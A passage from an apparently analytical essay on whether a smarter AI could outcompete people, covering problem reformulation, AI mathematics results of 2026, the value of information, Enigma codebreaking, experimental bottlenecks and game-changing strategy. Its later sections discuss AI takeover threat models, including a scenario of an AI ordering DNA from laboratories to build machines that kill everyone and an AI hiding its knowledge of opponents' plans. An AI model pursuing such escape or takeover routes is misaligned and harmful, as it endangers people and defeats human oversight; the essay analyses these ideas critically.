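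Most people start by placing dominoes. Kominers writes in *Kominers's Conundrums* that a hole is always left over, however densely the dominoes are packed. A program can try every arrangement, and one such search made 758,148 placements before it ruled out a covering. A modern computer does that almost instantly, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the board. A complete 8 × 8 board has about 13 million coverings, a 10 × 10 board has 259 billion, and a 12 × 12 board has 53 quadrillion.

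Counting the squares of each colour immediately shows that dominoes cannot cover the damaged board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The same argument works for a board with a million squares on each side.

Counting colours doesn't settle every board. Suppose someone removes the two light squares next to a dark corner square, and two dark squares elsewhere. The board still has 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner. Solipsys' *The Mutilated Chessboard Revisited* gives a more general test: whether any group of light squares has fewer dark neighbours in total than there are squares in the group. If the board has equal numbers of each colour and no group fails the test, a covering exists. A computer can determine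 in polynomial time whether a covering exists, without checking every group.

Covering a board with dominoes is a tractable problem that looked intractable only to people who were searching through arrangements. A skeptic can fairly object that the example doesn't show how to avoid a problem that is hard for every method.

### Pigeons and proofs

The pigeonhole problem, which ordinary SAT solvers fail on, shows how much the difficulty of a proof can depend on its language. Those solvers reason by *resolution*, which combines two rules when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", resolution derives "B or C". A resolution proof that a formula has no solution repeats this step until it reaches a contradiction.

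In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't fit in n holes with one pigeon per hole. His theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, and it applies to every possible resolution proof. The domino problem, which John McCarthy proposed in 1964 as a "tough nut" for automated proof systems, is also exponentially hard for resolution.

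Stephen Cook had already published a short pigeonhole proof in 1976, using a version of resolution that lets the proof define new variables. The proof assumes that n + 1 pigeons fit in n holes, each in its own hole. It then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If a different pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the removed pigeon's hole, so n pigeons now fit in n − 1 holes. Repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption. The new variables record where each pigeon is after each rearrangement, and the proof's length grows only polynomially with n.

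A solver that could invent such definitions would beat a resolution solver that had any realistic amount of extra computing. But there are endless possible definitions, and most are useless. Cook knew which ones to add because he understood the argument he wanted to make.

If P ≠ NP, no reformulation can make every instance of an NP-hard problem easy. If a computer could quickly restate any instance and then quickly solve the new version, the two steps would together be a fast method for the original problem. Adams's point that hardness results cover every possible method therefore applies to reformulations too. Reformulations can still help with particular families of instances, such as the pigeonhole formulas, or replace the original question with an easier one whose answer is just as useful.

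### Missionaries and cannibals

The computer scientist Saul Amarel studied reformulation in detail in 1968, using an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings.

One way to describe a position is to list where the boat and each of the six people are. Since it makes no difference which missionary is on which bank, counting the missionaries and cannibals on the left bank can replace listing each person. Amarel then simplified the safety rule to say that every safe position has all the missionaries on one bank or equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each. If missionaries are on both banks, any imbalance would leave them outnumbered on one side, because the two groups are the same size.

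The table shows how these changes shrink the puzzle, and how they would affect a larger version with 50 people in each group. The larger version has a boat for four, because two seats would no longer be enough.

| Positions to consider | 3 in each group | 50 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement of named people and the boat | 128 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Every combination of numbers on the left bank, and the boat | 32 | 5,202 |
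| Safe combinations only | 20 | 302 |

Dropping the names reduces the growth from exponential to quadratic, and a further restatement makes it linear. Amarel also noticed that reversing a solution and swapping the banks gives another solution, so a program needs to search only half the journey.

Amarel worked out these improvements himself, hoping that programs would eventually learn to do the same. For decades afterwards, people usually chose the representation and computers searched within it. If that were still true, AI would depend on people for the step that matters most here.

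### How people find the colouring

The psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon argued that reformulating a problem involves search, even when it seems like a flash of inspiration. They tested this view in 1990 with the domino problem, giving each participant one of four boards. One board had blank squares, and another had squares coloured black and pink. The other two had words printed on alternate squares, "black" and "pink" on one and "bread" and "butter" on the other.

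People with the "bread" and "butter" board solved the problem about twice as fast as those with the blank board. They needed one hint on average, compared with about three for the blank board, and the other two groups fell in between. All four boards posed the same problem, but the words made it easier to notice that neighbouring squares come in two kinds. Without such a clue, one graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the problem and filled 61 pages of a notebook but did not solve it.

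Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a new representation much as they search for a solution. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls this the "nothing special" approach, in which insight problems are hard only because the search space is huge or badly defined. People who are stuck can look for what every failed attempt has in common. With the dominoes, the last two uncovered squares are always the same colour.

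Presentation affects how hard other puzzles are too. In the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. Kaplan (1988) reports in *AHA!* that everyone solved it when the tacks were beside the box, but only 43 percent did when the tacks were inside. Duncker's groups were tiny, and the 43 percent was three people out of seven. A later experiment by Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg found a smaller effect. Everyone solved the problem when a picture had separate labels for the box and the tacks, compared with 77 percent when the only label was "tacks".

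Prior knowledge also helps. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that chess players solve the domino problem faster than other people but do no better on a coin puzzle, where chess knowledge doesn't help. If finding a representation depends on search and relevant knowledge, a fast AI that has read most of what people have written should have an advantage.

Finding the right representation may not be enough to solve a problem. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tested 168 people on a puzzle about rearranging matchsticks. A hint towards the new representation and a hint that narrowed the initial search each had little effect alone. People given both did much better, because there was still a lot to search after they had changed their view of the problem.

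### Proteins

Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, is the most important practical case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Finding the best shape is NP-hard in some simplified models. In one of them, which researchers proved NP-hard in 1998, the chain lies on a grid and has only two kinds of link, those that avoid water and those that don't. The best shape puts as many water-avoiding links as possible next to one another.

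AlphaFold 2, the program that won Google DeepMind an international prediction contest in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from what it learned from known structures, instead of trying possible shapes to find the one with the lowest energy. Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. To predict a new structure, it also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. So two distant parts of the chain that tend to change together across many species are probably close together in the folded shape, and a few such pairs rule out most of the possible shapes.

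In the contest, AlphaFold's typical error in locating a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

The NP-hardness proof is still correct, but it applies to a method that finds the best shape for *any* chain, including chains that no living thing has ever made. Biologists mostly wanted to know the shapes of natural proteins, which evolution had already selected for folding reliably. Naam was right that better hardware hadn't overcome the general problem, but people most needed to solve the narrower one of natural proteins.

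AlphaFold 2 left a good deal unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, because it has fewer matching mutations to learn from. It usually gives one shape, even for proteins that have no fixed shape or switch between several. It is also poor at predicting how a single mutation will change a protein. Designing a drug takes much more than knowing a protein's shape, and most of the other steps still need experiments.

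The reformulation also depended on other people's work. Without the measured structures, DeepMind would have had nothing to train AlphaFold on.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

AlphaFold isn't strong evidence that AI can find reformulations for itself, because its developers chose its representation. Recent mathematics is better evidence. The Jacobian conjecture, stated in its modern form in 1939, concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a function changes volumes by the same factor everywhere (its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant), then a function of the same kind can undo it. Two different inputs would therefore never give the same output.

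On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on the social network X. He credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with asking the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work. The function turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

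The determinant is always −2, as the conjecture requires, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). This counterexample disproves the conjecture for three or more dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the two-dimensional case remained open.

The counterexample is quick to check, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. A function like this is made of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Its determinant could have degree 18, and about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients would then have to be zero, so there are far more conditions than choices.

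The formula has a symmetry that makes the search much smaller. If x is divided by a number t, y is multiplied by t and z is multiplied by t², the three outputs are multiplied by t², t and 1/t. In any function with this symmetry, the determinant depends only on xy and x²z. At degree seven, that leaves 26 coefficients to choose and at most 36 conditions to meet. Software might be able to solve a problem of that size, but somebody would have to think of trying this symmetry out of many possible ones.

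The finished formula doesn't show whether Fable found it through the symmetry or by testing many promising guesses. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because if Kaplan and Simon were right, a system that quickly searches through possible representations is doing what people do when they have an insight.

Faster search alone can't explain the other major counterexample of 2026. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n, eventually staying below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n¹·⁰¹. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May. Romik, in *A historic day for mathematics*, calls 20 May 2026 an important milestone in the history of the subject.

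No computer could have disproved Erdős's conjecture by listing arrangements of points, however many it tried, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit. A disproof needs a general method for constructing ever larger arrangements, and a proof that the method works. The model therefore had to find a mathematical idea, and mathematicians had looked for one for 80 years.

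These two results are strong evidence that AI can now find routes that experts have missed, but weaker evidence of how often it can, because failed attempts are rarely reported. The Jacobian counterexample was also short enough to fit in a social media post. A system that is good at finding short answers may do no better than anyone else when the shortest answer is enormously long.

### When there is no short route

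Some hard problems can't be made easy by restating them. An ordinary chessboard has a huge but finite number of positions, so theorists study chess on boards of any size, with more pieces as the board grows. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any method for deciding which side can force a win on these boards takes exponential time in the worst case. Their result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and it rules out any reformulation that would make every position easy.

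Even when a short proof exists, finding it can be intractable. In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof that is even roughly as short as the shortest one. More powerful kinds of proof, such as Cook's, allow shorter proofs but also give the searcher more possibilities to consider. Nobody can tell in advance whether another week of looking for a better representation will succeed or be as fruitless as the chemical engineer's 18 hours.

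Neither AI nor people can usually know whether a hard problem has a good representation until somebody solves it. This limits both, but AI could still have an advantage because it could try many representations at once and drop the ones that fail. The advantage would be large on problems where a good representation exists but is hard to notice, and small where none exists.

### Copying an idea

A reformulation is also unusually easy to copy. A child can learn the colouring argument in a minute, whereas a chess player can't acquire an engine's skill by reading its moves. On the day Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample, other people published computer-checked proofs that it worked. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it with the proof assistant Isabelle.

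Rivals may not even need the full details. After DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in a talk in late 2020, David Baker's group at the University of Washington used some of the same ideas to build RoseTTAFold. They published it in July 2021, just as DeepMind published its full method. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier programs.

A side that wants to keep its lead can keep a reformulation secret while using its results. For example, a drug company could sell a new medicine without explaining how its AI found the molecule. Competitors could copy the medicine if patents allowed it, but they would have to find the method themselves before they could design the next one.

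## Is it better to know more or to compute more?

Learning a fact can save as much searching as restating the problem can. A side that knows more may therefore beat one that computes faster, even if both face the same intractable problems. Some facts can only be learned by observation, however fast a side thinks, and people currently own most of the instruments.

### What a fact is worth

Suppose a gamble pays £100 or loses £80 with equal chance. It is worth £10 on average, so a gambler who can learn nothing more should accept it. If she can learn the outcome before choosing, she accepts only when she will win. She then gets £100 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth £50. The gain of £40 is the *value of information*, or how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a fact is learned first. If a is the choice, x the unknown fact and U the payoff, it equals

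E[maxₐ U(a, x)] − maxₐ E[U(a, x)],

where E is the average over x. In the first term the gambler chooses after learning x, and in the second she chooses before.

A tip that is only sometimes right is worth less than the full £40.

| How often the tip is right | Value of the gamble with the tip | Value of the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | £10 | £0 |
| 60% | £14 | £4 |
| 75% | £27.50 | £17.50 |
| 90% | £41 | £31 |
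| 100% | £50 | £40 |

A player who wins 55 percent of rounds will almost certainly win a long match, but a tip that is right 55 percent of the time doesn't help the gambler here. The gamble is worth £1 on average even when the tip predicts a loss, so the gambler should accept either way.

### What thinking can buy

If the gamble depends on a coin hidden under a cup, thinking about it won't help. A superintelligence that can't see the coin can expect £10, while a child who peeks can expect £50. If the gamble instead depends on whether the billionth digit of pi is even, someone who doesn't know the digit should still treat the chances as equal, but a computer can calculate it without observing anything new. Whoever can do the calculation gets the extra £40.

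In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when such thinking is worthwhile. They defined the *value of computation*, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes as the expected improvement in a decision minus a penalty for the computing required. An agent should keep thinking until no computation has a positive value, then act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) contrasts this with Ronald Howard's earlier theory of the value of information, which dealt with facts from outside the agent. It adds that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so even a superintelligence would have to rely on heuristics to decide what to think about.

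Neither a computation nor an observation is worth anything if it can't change the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that an agent that always seeks the most information can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the available benefit. Suppose a driver has two routes that differ by one second but doesn't know which is faster. Finding out provides a full bit of information (the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question) and saves half a second on average. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a bridge on the planned route is closed, which would delay the driver by three hours. A detour would take ten minutes longer than the planned route. On average, checking the bridge provides only 0.08 bits but saves 102 seconds.

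### Trading facts for computing power

Each useful yes-or-no fact halves the number of possibilities left to search, so 20 such facts reduce the work by a factor of about a million. If a lock has 60 switches, a person who already knows 20 of the positions would take about as long to open it as a machine that knows none of them but tries settings a million times faster. The thousandfold advantage in computing power discussed earlier reduces search time by about as much as knowing ten such facts.

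Sensors can provide such facts directly. Working out distances from a camera image takes a lot of computation. Gwern notes that a self-driving car can instead use laser sensors, which would only distract a human driver. A car with worse vision than a person's may still measure the distance to the next vehicle more precisely.

The exchange rate between knowledge and computation holds only if the facts are independent of one another and each divides the remaining possibilities about evenly. The searcher also needs a way to use a fact without testing every possibility against it.

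### How the Allies read Enigma

German forces in the Second World War enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three wired rotors. A reflector sent the current back by a different path to light up the enciphered letter. The rotors moved as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time.

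Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, calculates how many ways the machine could be set up. The middle column below allows for every possible way of wiring the parts. The last column gives the number the Allies typically faced during the war, when they knew the wiring and the usual number of plugboard cables.

| Part of the machine | Possibilities in theory | Possibilities in practice |
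|---|---|---|
| Plugboard connections | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Choice and order of rotors | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 60 |
| Starting positions of the rotors | 17,576 | 17,576 |
| Positions of the rotors' notched rings | 676 | 676 |
| Reflector wiring | 8 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Total | 3 × 10¹¹⁴ | 1 × 10²³ |

Knowing the equipment was therefore worth the answers to about 304 yes-or-no questions. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring in December 1932, using mathematics and documents that a German spy had sold to the French. Poland shared its methods with Britain and France in July 1939, five weeks before the war. According to *Enigma machine*, Gordon Welchman, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, wrote that without Poland's help his section's work "would never have gotten off the ground".

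The remaining 10²³ settings were still too many to try. A machine testing a billion a second would have needed 3.4 million years, and the Germans changed the settings on most networks every day.

Guessed plaintext, which the codebreakers called a *crib*, reduced the work further. One outpost in North Africa regularly sent "Keine besonderen Ereignisse" ("nothing to report"). Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so the codebreakers could slide this 25-letter phrase along a message and reject any position where a letter matched the ciphertext letter below it. This test alone eliminated about 62 percent of the wrong positions.

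Once the crib was in the right place, it contained enough information to reject nearly all of the 10²³ settings, but checking them one at a time would still have taken millions of years. Alan Turing designed a machine, the *bombe*, that used the crib more efficiently. For each arrangement of the rotors, it tested one plugboard connection by tracing the consequences through the crib. If they led to contradictions, it could reject the arrangement and trillions of plugboard settings at once. The bombe had to search only about a million rotor arrangements (60 × 17,576), and the codebreakers worked out the other settings afterwards. They needed both the crib and an efficient method for using it.

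German operators also gave away information. Until May 1940, they enciphered each message's three-letter key twice in a row, and the Poles exploited the resulting relationship between the first and fourth letters. Some operators also began the day with the rotors close to where they had just set the rings. John Herivel, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, predicted this habit, and on a good day it cut the 17,576 possible ring settings to a few dozen or fewer.

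### When knowledge didn't help

Reading the enemy's messages did not guarantee a good result. *SIGINT successes and failures* describes a convoy commander who ignored instructions to avoid a group of U-boats because his escorts needed to refuel and the weather was better on another route. Only two of his tankers reached port. On Crete in May 1941, the defenders had warning of the German airborne invasion but still lost the island. The website worldhistory.us cites this as a case where good information was useless without adequate means to act on it.

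The British also had to protect their source, because the Germans could have changed their ciphers if they had found out. At first, the British disguised the decrypted messages as reports from an imaginary agent called Boniface. London Review of Books' *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* denies that this cover story was what limited the messages' value in North Africa before 1942. The messages had gaps, and did not warn the British that Germany would intervene in the Mediterranean. After the German navy added a fourth rotor for its U-boats, the Allies couldn't read those messages for a long time, and needed captured documents and faster bombes to read them again.

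An AI that learned its opponents' plans would have similar problems. It would need a way to act on what it knew, and acting might alert them to the leak.

### Could an AI deduce relativity from a falling apple?

The more a superintelligence could infer from each observation, the fewer observations it would need. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Its people receive a picture of about 4.2 million bits through flickering stars, at roughly one bit a second, and further pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From the first few, they work out much of the physics of the universe the pictures came from. Much later, they outwit the senders, who think far more slowly.

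Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data, since one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a picture contains millions of bits, so he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people have achieved.

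His standard of perfect inference is *Solomonoff induction*, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer can represent, gives more weight to simpler ones, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. It would need infinite computing power. Any real AI would have to find the right hypothesis by a limited search, so how much it could learn from three frames depends on computation as well as data.

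titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as the odds-chess experimenter, replied in 2023 that the apple would not reveal even Newton's law of gravity. By that law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other, but in ten seconds the attraction would move each one only about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. On a webcam, the apples would seem to fall side by side without attracting each other at all, which looks like evidence against Newton.

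To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed massive lead balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Astronomers found through long and precise observation that the predicted orbit of Mercury was off by about a hundredth of a degree per century, which was part of the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton. More frames of the apple wouldn't replace such measurements, because each new frame mostly repeats the last. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations that didn't include relativity.

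Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One estimated that the basic equations of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a picture can contain megabytes. Another reader replied that the AI's hypothesis would also have to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more information than the equations.

titotal's argument is strongest against the idea that the AI would *know* the theory was true. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's actual claim that the AI would think of it. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began working towards general relativity in 1907 from much the same thought, that a person in a closed box couldn't distinguish gravity from acceleration.

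Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, also uses general relativity as an example of a discovery made with scarce data, but argues that generative AI lacks a mechanism for inventing such explanations. AI's discoveries in mathematics later in 2026 make such a general limit less plausible, although mathematics doesn't require guessing how the physical world works. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose checking more directly by giving an AI only the data that people had before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery.

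An AI that had thought of a thousand plausible theories, including the right one, would still need evidence to decide which to trust when designing a machine.

### When measuring is easier than calculating

A real AI wouldn't need to deduce relativity, because it could look it up. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that intelligence can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere, and today's AI systems start with much of what people have published. titotal accepts this but points out that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to calculate their consequences.

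The example comes from titotal's own field. A material's *band gap* is a range of energies that its electrons can't have. It determines the colour of an LED, for instance. Calculating it exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, Naam's example of a hard problem. Just writing down the state of 28 electrons in salt, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

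Physicists use approximations instead. With N electrons, the computing time of one common method grows as N³ and that of a more accurate one as N⁴. In titotal's illustration, the faster method takes a minute for 100 electrons and the more accurate one takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, they take about two years and 19,000 years. The faster method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two, and in a 2006 comparison the more accurate one was still wrong by 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. An AI might find better approximations, but nobody has shown that a fast and accurate one exists for every property of every material.

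Researchers can avoid the calculation by shining light on a sample and measuring which wavelengths it absorbs. The electrons in the sample follow the exact equation whether or not anyone can solve it. For such a question, an hour with the right instrument can help more than any realistic increase in computing power.

Calculation can still reduce the number of measurements. Researchers looking for a new material can use a rough calculation to discard 90 percent of a thousand candidates and a slower one to discard 90 percent of the rest, and then make only the remaining ten in the laboratory.

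Some facts leave no trace in the data an AI has. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with someone for a week and must guess the name of that person's first cat, a name that a stranger chose twenty years earlier. If nothing in the conversation is correlated with the name, Yudkowsky would agree that guessing is hopeless, and the AI would have to ask somebody.

### How many experiments would an AI need?

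titotal applies the same reasoning to a plan that Yudkowsky has described, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build tiny machines that kill everyone. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is impossible to calculate in advance above 99 percent. This is a guess, not a calculation, but if it is right, the AI would have to experiment. That would take time and give people more chances to notice.

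In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, one commenter argues that an AI wouldn't have to succeed at the first attempt. The commenter says machine learning has already greatly reduced the number of experiments needed in drug research and materials science, so a superintelligence might need far fewer trials than people do. A critic replies that the popular claim is that an AI would succeed the first time. That objection is fair, but an AI that can fail a few times and try again could still be dangerous.

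In 2025, the company Chai Discovery used an AI model to design antibodies (proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 52 targets. About 16 percent of the designs worked, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for earlier computational methods. This reduces the number of independent designs a laboratory needs to test for a 95 percent chance of at least one success from about 3,000 to 18.

The designs' chances of success weren't independent, though. Chai tested up to 20 designs for each target, and for half of the targets, none worked. If each design had had an independent 16 percent chance, all 20 would have failed only about 3 percent of the time. Some targets were evidently much harder for the model than others, and only the experiments showed which ones. An antibody that attaches to its target still has to go through years of tests before it can become a medicine.

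In other work, AI has made progress by running more experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had used an automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures and reduce the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. A person could hardly have planned and interpreted so many tests unaided, but GPT-5 still needed the laboratory to find the result.

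Experiments also limit how much fast thinking can help. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes a month in the laboratory and a month of human thought, or 20 months in total. An AI that thinks instantly would still take ten months. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only three rounds, it would finish in three months. More laboratories wouldn't shorten this if each round depended on the results of the last.

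One of the skeptics' better arguments is that people can refuse an AI access to laboratories, sensors and private records. But a drug company that keeps AI out of its laboratory may fall behind one that doesn't, so many companies will want to grant access. People also can't withdraw what they have already published, and an AI that has read millions of papers may find that somebody has already done the experiment it needs.

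## Can the cleverer side change the rules?

A drug company that decides whether an AI can use its laboratory is setting the terms on which the AI competes. A player who can set such terms may not need to be better at the game. Changing a game alters what the players can do or what they get for doing it, unlike restating a problem, as in the domino puzzle, which leaves the problem unchanged.

### Five things a company can change

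In *The Right Game*, a 1995 article for managers, Brandenburger and Nalebuff argue that changing a game can bring far greater gains than playing the existing one well. They list five elements of a game that a company can change.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Players | A buyer encourages a second supplier to enter the market |
| Added values | Nintendo keeps shops short of game cartridges, so that each shop needs Nintendo more than Nintendo needs it |
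| Rules | A seller promises to match any lower price, so rivals gain little by cutting theirs |
| Tactics (what players believe) | The *New York Post* cuts its price to 25 cents on Staten Island alone, to show the *Daily News* what a price war would cost |
| Scope (links to other games) | Sega launches a more powerful console, which Nintendo is slow to match because it would hurt sales of the old one |

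One of their cases concerns the sweetener aspartame, which Monsanto sold as NutraSweet for $70 a pound while it held the patents. When the European patent expired in 1987, the Holland Sweetener Company started selling its own version. Holland could supply only about 5 percent of the world market, but Monsanto cut its European price to between $22 and $30 a pound. Holland had higher costs and lost money. When the American patent expired in 1992, Coca-Cola and Pepsi signed new long-term contracts with Monsanto that saved them about $200 million a year combined.

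Holland changed the game just by joining it, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi got most of the benefit. Brandenburger and Nalebuff think Holland should have asked the two companies for a guaranteed contract before building its factory, while they still needed it to enter.

They explain *added value* with a card game. A professor holds 26 black cards, and 26 students hold one red card each. A dean pays $100 for every pair of one black and one red card. Each student must agree with the professor on how to split the $100. Neither can earn anything from that pair without the other, so they might split it equally, which would give the professor $1,300 in total.

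Now suppose the professor burns three black cards in front of the class. Three students will end up with nothing, so the professor can replace any student, and each has little bargaining power. If the students settle for $10 each, the professor makes 23 × $90, or $2,070. Burning the cards destroys $300 of prize money but earns the professor an extra $770.

*Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004) formalizes this idea as a two-stage model. Players first make moves that shape the competitive environment, such as burning cards, and then compete or bargain within it. Even a student who negotiated brilliantly would do badly if the professor had already burned the cards.

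### Winning by giving up an option

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can also gain by removing some of their own options. One of his examples is two trucks that meet on a road wide enough for only one. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with driver A's first in each pair.

| | B backs up | B stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs up** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
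| **A stays put** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants the other to back up, but would rather back up than stay stuck. If A breaks the truck's reverse gear and B sees it happen, only the bottom row is left. B now gets 1 for backing up and 0 for staying put, so B backs up and A gets 3. Schelling called this kind of move a *commitment*.

A doesn't need to be the better driver or thinker. The trick works best on an opponent clever enough to understand it. It fails if B doesn't notice the broken gear. If both drivers break their gears at the same moment, they are both stuck.

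### Winning by changing the question

In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker collected cases of politicians who won votes without changing anyone's mind, a skill he called *heresthetic*. One case concerns a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to help pay for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. A simplified version of the case has three groups of members, any two of which make a majority.

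| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Aid, except to segregated schools | Aid to all schools | No aid |
| Southern Democrats | Aid to all schools | No aid | Aid, except to segregated schools |
| Republicans | No aid | Aid, except to segregated schools | Aid to all schools |

If the only vote is between aid to all schools and no aid, the two groups of Democrats pass the bill. If the House votes on the amendment first, Northern Democrats and Republicans add it, and Southern Democrats and Republicans then defeat the amended bill. The House did pass Powell's amendment and then reject the bill. Riker argued that some Republicans had supported the amendment to defeat the bill, although another political scientist, Gerry Mackie, has disputed that the amendment caused the bill's defeat.

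Opponents can answer this kind of move with one of their own. Riker also discusses a trial in the Roman Senate in about AD 105 over what to do with the freed slaves of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. Pliny the Younger wanted to acquit them. His side was the largest but had no majority, so he persuaded the Senate to choose between acquittal, banishment and execution in a single vote. The leader of those who wanted execution then dropped his proposal and joined the supporters of banishment, which apparently won.

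Both Powell and Pliny needed a seat in the chamber. An outsider who spotted the same opportunity would have had to persuade a member to act on it.

### Eurisko's fleets

The clearest case of a machine doing this comes from Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. Designing a ship involved about 50 choices with roughly ten options each, and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships. That allows about 10⁵⁰ possible ships and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible fleets. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet using a mathematical model.

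Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had never played Traveller or watched anyone play it. He gave his program Eurisko 146 of the game's concepts and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, mostly at random at first, and simulated battles between versions. After each battle, it compared the two fleets, formed rules that could explain why one had won, and used those rules to choose later alterations. This took 1,300 hours of computing, according to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), and about 10,000 battles, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

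Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California. Most of them were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Lenat describes a typical battle.

| Rounds of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

Eurisko's fleet lost more than two ships for every one it sank, but it had started with nearly five times as many as its first opponent. It finished that opponent off in the fifth round. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and Eurisko's fleet won the tournament.

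Some of the fleet's strengths came from oddities in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first such hit.

In one simulation, the only survivor on the losing side was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. Eurisko added a similar ship to its fleet, and that ship decided the final. Lenat told his opponent that if the battle went badly, he would leave only that ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs, and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered.

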